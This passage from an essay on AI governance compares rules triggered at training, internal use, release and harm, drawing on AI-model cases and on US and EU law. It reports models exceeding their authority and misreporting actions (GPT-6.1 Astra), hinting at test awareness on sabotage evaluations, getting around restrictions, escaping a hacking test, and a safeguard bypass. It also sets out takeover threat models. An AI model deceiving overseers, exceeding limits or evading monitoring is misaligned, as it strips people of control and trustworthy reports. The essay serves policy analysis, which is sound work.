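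During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI presents full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a long-term aim. It thinks no one can yet make them as rigorous for AI, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

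### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

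The reason was the model's behaviour, not a new level of ability. OpenAI had prepared to release GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards, even though people could do enormous damage by misusing it. Extra safeguards against misuse by customers are less useful when the model itself exceeds its authority and misreports its actions.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.1 Astra in their own work before the decision, or whether any continued to use it afterwards. OpenAI normally gives employees a model before the public, so they may well have had this one, which was due out within weeks. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "in the company" as well as for users, but that is a goal and doesn't show whether staff used this model.

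Whether OpenAI also withdrew the model from its staff matters because cancelling a release protects only the people who would have used the product or been harmed by its misuse. If employees kept using the model, it could still exceed its instructions while it had access to the company's source code, and someone could still steal the weights. Withdrawing it from them too would have removed much more of the risk.

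### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers have usually examined one model shortly before its release. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without the usual restrictions, and to the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

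METR took a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found small rogue deployments plausible. The review assessed whole companies, including their best internal models and how the companies used and monitored them. METR designed it to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company is about to release anything. This suits risks from internal use, which can change when staff give the same model wider permissions. Repetition is also necessary because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

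The companies took part voluntarily. Each received a private report first and decided which of its confidential information METR could make public. METR could therefore publish a general conclusion without some of the evidence readers would need to check it.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as employees. It compared them to examiners who work permanently inside a bank, though a bank examiner has a regulator's authority and METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Even a narrow redaction can remove the most important evidence, as happened in METR's study of research speed at the company. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

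OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which study models' behaviour or inner workings. The four groups work in a secure environment at OpenAI, each within an agreed scope, and have rules on conflicts of interest. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An agreed scope makes the work manageable but could keep an assessor from examining a problem that neither side anticipated.

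### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Assessors with full access would still need tests that work. In October, Apollo Research tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon for sabotage and deception. The model misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and once greeted the evaluators in its private reasoning. Apollo therefore had less confidence in the improvement. On Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, the model did better than people and came close to the maximum score. A score that high shows the minimum a model can do, but not how much more it could do.

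Companies can leave a safety margin for such uncertainty. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for tests that would leave room for a sixfold increase in training scale before a model became dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It also extended the maximum time between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

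Faster progress can use up such a margin before the next test. Suppose a company's training scale triples every six months. A sixfold margin then lasts almost ten months, comfortably longer than a six-month testing interval. If the scale triples every three months instead, the margin lasts less than five months, and a model could cross the threshold between two tests that the company carried out exactly on schedule. (The growth rates are invented.)

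A rule tied to a stage avoids part of this problem because a company always knows when it is about to start a training run or give the model to its staff, even though it may not know whether the model can automate research or help to build a weapon. It can isolate the model, protect the weights and turn on monitoring at those moments without waiting for a test result. The company still needs evidence about the model to decide whether to go further, and OpenAI had enough evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra to cancel its release.

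## Laws and government orders: which stage they act on

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily. In June 2026, the US government forced an AI model out of general use for the first time, three days after that model went on public sale.

### The order on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave a few Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter told the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers.

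The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models.

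The government described the events differently. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response to the problem.

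Anthropic's comparison comes from its own tests, and a bypass that unlocks easy tasks might help someone find another that unlocks harder tasks. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking skills, which is hard to explain if it was worried about the capability itself. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the Commerce Department had published no criteria, so other companies could not tell what would lead to a similar order.

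The department relied on export law, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule fits customers badly, because they send questions and receive answers but never get the model's weights. The rule applies more clearly to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, so the order had its firmest legal basis for the company's own staff, even though it was prompted by fear of misuse by outsiders.

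Rozenshtein warned that the order might also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. American employees could legally keep using the model, even to build its successor. The order may have slowed internal use, as *Beware delaying public deployment* notes, but it did not stop development.

On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department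 kept the power to reimpose the controls.

The underlying model could do the same things on 1 July as on 12 June. Anthropic had changed the model's safeguards and its own relationship with the government, so a planner who tracked only the model's capability could not have predicted either date.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary federal framework

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved organisations access to the model, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

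OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's case, and Fortune (2026) drew the same contrast. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. The White House then cleared the model after technical tests and talks with the company. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, gave 9 July as the date of public release, a delay of 13 days.

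This request was less disruptive than the Fable order because nobody lost a product they were already using. But it covered only outside access, so it could not have prevented OpenAI's models from escaping an internal hacking test later in July.

Both interventions came soon after President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets a capability threshold. Agencies had until 1 August to design a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners.

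Holmberg describes this as access before public release, but the period in the text runs up to limited release, which usually comes earlier. If a model moves from staff to partners within a month, as Claude Mythos Preview probably did, the full 30 days could begin before the company's own staff were using it. An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

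The framework is voluntary, and the order says nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an older law to require a licence for Fable 5, so companies can't rely on the new order alone to know which rules apply to them.

### Three statutes compared

California, New York and the European Union have laws that apply before anyone has found a problem with a particular model. All three use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover.

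| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| During training | Published safety framework, including security for unreleased weights | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Notice to the European Commission; the code adds light tests during development |
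| Internal use | Risk review before extensive use; summaries every three months | The same | Disputed if the model never goes on the market |
| Release | Published report on the model and its risks | The same | Risk report to the EU's AI Office under the code |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

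The main American duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must define capability thresholds, which the company chooses, and cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the company sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state learns something about models that outsiders can't see. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a confidential way to submit the summary. An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this information public, but a late amendment removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a bill analysis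 by the California Legislature.

Three months between summaries is a long time at the current pace of AI development. If Anthropic had sent a summary the day before its staff began using Mythos Preview in February, the next would have been due in late May, more than six weeks after the company announced the model publicly. The law also sets no level of risk at which staff must stop using a model. The California State Assembly calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down before they started training it.

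New York's law is very similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March. One difference is that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement applies to development itself, though the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The penalty for a first violation of the act is at most $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company with these duties.

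Neither state treats giving outsiders a model as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's partners got access to a model to repair their own software, so a limited release of that kind would seem to count as deployment. The company's report on the model would then be due at the limited release, even if the model were not yet public.

The incident-reporting rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. In New York, a company must report the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, and California adopted the same condition when it narrowed its bill. The EU's code, by contrast, calls for signatories to report a serious security breach, including the loss of weights, within five days. If a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases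 catastrophic risk, the state laws require the company to report it even if nobody is hurt.

### The European dispute over internal models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks and secure it against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

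It is much less clear what the Act requires of a company that never sells its model. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its recitals (introductory notes) also suggest that a company's own model is not on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. On this reading, a model used only to automate research at an AI company could never fall under the Act.

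The opposing argument starts from the same recital, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. A company that uses an internal model to run a product for European customers would struggle to argue that this use is purely internal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that, in most cases, "deploy" could be interpreted more broadly than public or commercial release.

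For a model that stays in an American laboratory, the argument for applying the research exclusion seems stronger than the argument for covering the model. The case for coverage gets stronger the more the company's European customers depend on the model. Once a company puts a model on the European market, it must also account for risks from the model's development. This requirement still leaves out models that a company intends to keep to itself.

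American requirements on internal use may not last either. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to a December 2025 order that sought to override state AI laws. If the federal government succeeded, the quarterly summaries could disappear, and the June order contains no equivalent.

### One model and five deadlines

A rule can take effect on a calendar date, when training reaches a certain amount of computation, when a test detects a capability, when the company releases the model, or when somebody suffers harm. These dates can be far apart, as a hypothetical model shows.

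A company starts training a model on 1 November 2026 and plans to use 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 90 days. Staff begin using the finished model on 1 February 2027. Partners get it on 1 April and the public on 1 September. In October the model carries out an attack on hospital computers without human supervision, and more than 50 patients die.

| What triggers the rule | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
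| Computing power | 1 November 2026 | Training starts on a run planned to pass both thresholds |
| Calendar | 1 January 2027 | New York's law takes effect |
| Measured capability | 15 February 2027 | Testers find that the model can break into well-protected systems |
| Release | 1 April 2027 | Partners get access |
| Observed harm | 10 October 2027 | The model attacks the hospitals |

The earliest and latest dates are more than eleven months apart. The computing rule can apply on the first day because both state laws cover a developer that has started training and intends to pass the threshold. The model itself becomes a "frontier model" only when it has passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on about 1 December at a steady pace. European notice could be due even earlier, since the company knows the run's size when planning it.

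Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, because a model for translating poetry could exceed the threshold while a dangerous model stayed under it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later, just above the European threshold. After three years it would take less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both thresholds. The California Legislature expected something like this, warning in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires a yearly review of the definition, starting by 1 January 2027.

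The date New York's law takes effect is unrelated to the model, which is two thirds of the way through training at that point. A calendar rule helps ensure that a company or regulator has its procedures ready. It can also force a company to report regularly, but a fixed interval covers more progress as research speeds up.

A capability rule acts closest to when the danger arises, but its timing depends on when someone runs the right test. In the example, staff have already used the model for two weeks. If the company had joined the federal framework, the government could have had access from 2 March, 30 days before the partners. A better test in January would have given everyone more warning without any change to the model.

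The release rule doesn't cover two months of internal use, and wouldn't cover a model that the company never released. If it counted only public release, it wouldn't apply until September. Under the harm rule, which applies last, New York would receive a report by 13 October and California by 25 October. These reports might help prevent a second attack.

Unlike any of these, the order on Fable 5 was triggered by a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards on a model already in public use. In the example, an order on the same schedule would arrive on 4 September, in time for the hospitals but seven months after the model could first have caused trouble inside the company.

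### Acting early or waiting for harm

One argument for acting early is that some harms are irreversible. A regulator can order a company to stop selling a model, but it can't get back stolen weights or cure the victims of a biological weapon. Another is that governments need time to act. The June order gave agencies 30 to 60 days for most of its tasks. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally and was selling a model of the same class 105 days later. If an agency waits for an incident before it hires testers, it won't finish hiring before the next model arrives.

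The case for waiting is that early action relies on predictions, while its drawbacks are certain. The Fable order cut off a model over a bypass that had caused no known harm, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use that model. Anthropic also said applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason to reduce Europe's dependence on American AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger justification for restrictions that come before anyone has demonstrated harm. Delaying only the public release can also leave outsiders further behind the company.

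These objections are much stronger against a ban than against a duty to report. A company that notifies the Commission about a harmless model has done some unnecessary paperwork, but a government that withdraws the model has taken a useful tool from everyone, including people who repair software. It makes sense to require notification, security and monitoring from the start of training, when nobody knows much about the model, and to demand more evidence before forcing a product off the market.

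Evidence that a model is dangerous can come before anyone is hurt, such as when testers show that it helps with a weapon or monitors catch it evading oversight. Waiting for a few small incidents may be reasonable for a software flaw that a company can repair overnight, but it isn't reasonable for a pandemic.

Anthropic objected to the export-control order on its models, but it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair legal process. *Fable's Return and Fallout* is more doubtful about intervention, but also asks for predictable standards if it happens. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write them. Days before the order, Amodei proposed that the government be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessments find too dangerous. If Congress adopts that wording, it will have to decide whether deployment includes use by the company's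 own staff. The Commerce Department's letter applied to those employees only if they were foreign.

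## Harms that grow with adoption

A law that applies only after public release can miss a stolen model, or a faulty one that is training its successor. Other harms can't happen until AI is in wide use. For example, a model that could do every job in an insurance company doesn't put anyone out of work while it remains in a laboratory. For these harms, the date a capability arrives is either the wrong date to plan by or only part of what a planner needs to know.

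### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI system trying to seize it. Governments and companies serve people fairly well today partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. In the United States, labour accounts for about 60% of GDP measured by income, and consumer spending for about 70% of GDP measured by expenditure. People can therefore influence institutions by striking, resigning or shopping elsewhere, as well as by voting. As AI takes over their work and their decisions, they lose much of this influence.

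Losses in one part of society would lead to losses in others. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. A firm that keeps its human staff on principle loses business to cheaper rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have little influence compared with AI systems but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle even to meet their basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. Dependence alone doesn't prove that they have, since people depend completely on the electricity grid and still decide who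 runs it.

This harm grows as organisations hand work over to AI. Economic growth from AI depends on the same process, so in Kokotajlo's inequality the two lags are probably similar. Economic statistics are therefore much more useful as a warning of this harm than of a sudden takeover. A steady fall in labour's share of income would be a warning sign, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking such measures of human influence.

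The change might still be abrupt in some industries. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that combine people and AI reduce their human share continuously as AI improves. But if an industry has split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can make machine production cheaper than human production and put the all-human firms out of business at once.

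Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide early data on a milder problem in *Who's in Charge?*. They used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude on whether they could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and seem to have sent them unchanged, which a few later regretted.

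A rare problem can still affect many people. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and the problem occurred in one in 2,000 of them (both figures are invented), it would occur 50,000 times a day. A hundred employees trying out the same model before release might not see it at all.

The problem appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data come from conversations that users submitted as feedback, so the increase may only reflect a change in who sends feedback. Users also rated the affected conversations more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse. This harm is much less severe than people losing control of their governments, but Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest one way the two could be connected. They note that teams of people and AI could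 outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected what their human members valued.

### Who would lose power, and whether they could stop it

Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson points out that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. But only a small fraction of people own much capital, so Davidson expects power to end up with a few owners, executives and officials. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, likewise told Qureshi that gradual changes, as well as coups, could concentrate power in a small elite.

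Davidson also asks how this elite could lose power in turn. If AI systems do what their owners want, the few dozen people running the leading companies and governments could ask the systems for honest advice and agree on a way to stay in control. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone is disempowered even though researchers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

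Income from capital is less secure than this suggests. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work. Once their work has no value, they depend entirely on a government to protect their property or pay them a benefit, and that government no longer needs their labour. Formal authority can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. But kings lost that say largely through civil wars and revolutions, so their history is weak evidence for a quiet, gradual loss of power.

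Davidson's objection about timing matters more for planning. A harm that unfolds over years gives people time to study it and respond with AI's help, so much of the work could wait. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that people shouldn't assume they will have such helpful AI, since it would have to come out of the same gradual process. Davidson is right that a slow harm gives more warning than a takeover, but the longer people wait, the less power they have to act on the warning. Rules about who owns and taxes AI systems will be easier to win while companies still need workers who can strike.

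People might strike as the harms from AI adoption grow. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and people's dislike of being pushed, so society slides into catastrophe almost unopposed. Jedlička compares the public's reaction to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it even if its finances are sound. Expectations about AI could likewise cause serious conflict before the AI exists, so some social effects may come before the capability.

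Opposition makes a smooth decline less likely, but doesn't guarantee that people win. Davidson thinks it much more likely that some people would keep their power, but also sketches the strongest case for a future in which everyone loses it. In that future, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller sellers compete for customers with systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and people who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. The approval ratings that Sharma and colleagues found are a small piece of evidence that customers might choose flattering systems.

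### Power stations, factories and robots

The most extreme form of AI takeover, in which AI systems kill everyone, may also be possible only after wide deployment. Computers still need people to supply their electricity, repairs and eventually new chips. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI system remains vulnerable until it can replace these people, and that people would notice an ordinary robot industry being built and attack it before it was complete.

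In January 2026, Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a milestone based on this requirement, which she called a *self-sufficient AI population*. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they rely on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Capability alone isn't enough to reach it. If power stations still depended on human workers when everyone died, AI systems that knew how to run the stations might not be able to build the necessary robots before the electricity failed.

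In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about the lag between AI having the necessary cognitive abilities and becoming self-sufficient. Cotra reminded Lee that he had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had those abilities within ten years, but that it would lack the bodies.

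As evidence, Lee cites small delivery robots, which worked well on a university campus six years before the debate and seemed about to appear on every pavement, but are still far from common. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to at least 100 million cheap, repairable robots. Much of what chip workers know has also never been written down, so Lee thinks that if they all disappeared, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories.

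Cotra answers that software holds robots back more than hardware does, and that AI companies have a strong incentive to automate chip production because they can't get enough chips. She doubts adoption within the AI industry would lag capability by more than a couple of years. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she expects AI to take over AI research first. Automating the production of chips, power and robots would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines. Lee has the better historical evidence, but none of his examples had AIs doing research on the remaining problems.

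A takeover doesn't have to wait for any of this if people keep the machines running. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly hold firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous factories, because it requires only cognitive advances. Most workers already follow instructions from people they have never met, and a police officer will arrest someone because a computer shows a warrant. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would require tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

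Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, too many for an AI system to coerce in secret. If automation reduced that number to a few thousand, a small group of willing or frightened helpers might be enough to keep the system running.

AI systems could also take control first and build the industry afterwards. Existing chips would keep working for some time, and nobody would be able to attack a robot factory that the government had ordered. The need for industry therefore helps predict when AI could survive without people, but it is much less useful for predicting when people could lose control. A planner who waited for robot factories could act years too late to prevent that loss.

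### Why the order of changes matters

Adoption also affects harms that could occur without it, because it changes the world in which the next capability arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) illustrates this with three possible futures.

In one future, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion. At that point, governments are much as they are today, few people have prepared, and the tools for coping are poor. In another, AI first speeds up many industries. By the time superintelligence is close, people have years of experience with AI agents and politicians take the subject seriously, but there may also be mass unemployment, new trillionaires and governments that can't keep up with private companies. In a third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions. This could help them foresee dangers and agree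 on how to respond, or leave them dependent on systems that mislead them.

The same dangerous model could thus appear on the same date in all three futures but pose a very different risk in each. Forethought concludes that people should try to influence the order in which AI capabilities arrive, for instance by speeding up forecasting and negotiation tools so that they come before superintelligence. Such tools can help without mass adoption. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, compares automated forecasting to satellite data, which few people use directly but which improves everyone's weather forecast.

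Some people would concentrate on the sudden explosion because it would leave the least time to react and few others are preparing for it. In December 2025, Forethought was unconvinced, partly because technology rarely advances in large jumps and AI already seemed close to causing other major changes. METR has since found that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic, which makes a short gap between ordinary life and superintelligence somewhat more likely. The speedup also makes protective tools more urgent, since they would have to spread before the research advances much further.

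### Access, intent and the chance of success

For misuse, a simple product shows how the stages combine:

*expected successful attacks = people with access × share who attempt harm × chance that an attempt succeeds*

When a new capability arrives, attempts to cause harm become more likely to succeed. Each wider release gives more people access. As defences spread, the chance of success falls again. The table compares 1,000 insiders, who use a model without safeguards, with 100 million members of the public. All the numbers are invented and cover one year.

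| Who has access | People | Share who attempt harm | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |
| Insiders, with a foreign government recruiting among them | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| Public, safeguards working | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Public, safeguards broken | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 |

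With ordinary insiders, the expected rate is one success every 1,000 years. Public release raises it to one a year, even though each attempt is a hundred times less likely to succeed. For misuse of this kind, a planner who tracked only when the capability arrived would miss most of the increase in risk. Defences can offset growth in the number of users. If the public grew to 400 million and better security cut the chance of success by three quarters, the expected rate would still be one a year.

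The risk from insiders is nevertheless more serious than it looks, because a recruited insider might steal the model's weights and publish them rather than attack anyone. A single theft would let anyone with enough computing power run the model without safeguards, moving the world from the second row of the table towards the last. A rival's open-weight release could have the same effect without a crime. The size of the harm also matters, but a stolen password and a pandemic count equally in the table.

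An average success rate can also obscure which people are dangerous. In the third row, 1,000 people attempt harm and one succeeds. Suppose that 990 of them are novices with no chance of success and the other ten are experts with a one-in-ten chance each. A safeguard that stopped every novice would block 99% of the attempts but prevent no successful attacks. A company that reported only the share of attempts it blocked would appear to have almost solved the problem.

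### One system with broad permissions

Multiplying the number of copies in use by the chance that each is harmful gives a poor estimate of the risk of loss of control. Each new user is another person who might want to do harm, but copies of one model share the same weights, so if one copy has a hidden harmful goal, the others probably have it too. Suppose a training method has a 1% chance of producing a model with such a goal. If developers used it to train 1,000 models independently, at least one would almost certainly have a harmful goal. If a company trains one model and runs 1,000 copies, the chance stays at about 1%, and running 100 million copies wouldn't change it much. But if the model does have the goal, every copy has it, and the copies might work together.

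Multiplying the incident rate by the amount of use is a reasonable way to estimate harm from careless mistakes. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally got around restrictions to finish a task, and more use meant more such incidents. This method fails for a system that plans, because such a system could behave well in millions of tasks and misbehave only when it had a good chance of success. A low rate of past incidents would then be weak evidence of how it would behave at the next opportunity.

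The risk of an AI system taking control depends more on what the system can access than on how many people use it. A single copy that can start training runs, change the monitoring software and read its own weights may have enough access to take control, while any number of copies that only answer questions about recipes would have few ways to do so. Wide adoption would still help a system after it escaped, because an economy full of AI agents and robots offers more money, computing power and machinery to exploit. But a regulator who ranked AI systems by their number of users would start with a popular chatbot, and might never get to an unreleased model that ten engineers had put in charge of training its successor.

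## Economic forecasts: the case of AI-assisted programming

An economist forecasting growth has to count AI's users, although that count would mislead a regulator looking for the most dangerous system. Programming shows that the forecast needs more than a user count. Programmers were among the first to adopt AI widely. Coding agents, which can carry out a whole programming task from a description, became a distinct product category only in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates from the traces these agents leave in code that 16–23% of 129,134 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had already adopted them. If slow adoption were the only thing holding back AI's economic impact, programmers should now be producing far more useful software.

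### From written code to software people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current apparent non-users would have been less reliable, because many of them use AI privately.

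The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

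Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. If a bank wants a new payment feature in its app, an agent might write the code in an hour, but a colleague still has to review it, testers have to try it with the bank's older systems, and the legal and support teams have to agree on a launch date. Writing code faster doesn't shorten any of these steps, and more code gives the reviewer more to read.

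Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight at some step (an invented weighting), this elasticity gives

*finished output = (½ × code<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human work<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>*

With 2.8 times as much code and the same human work, finished output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling the human work as well would more than double output. At this step, a still faster coding model would add almost nothing to output unless its code needed less checking or it took over the checking.

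Customer demand is a further limit. The study found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces it covered, which included Apple's App Store and Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, so they could miss large gains.

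### A company that ordered twice the output

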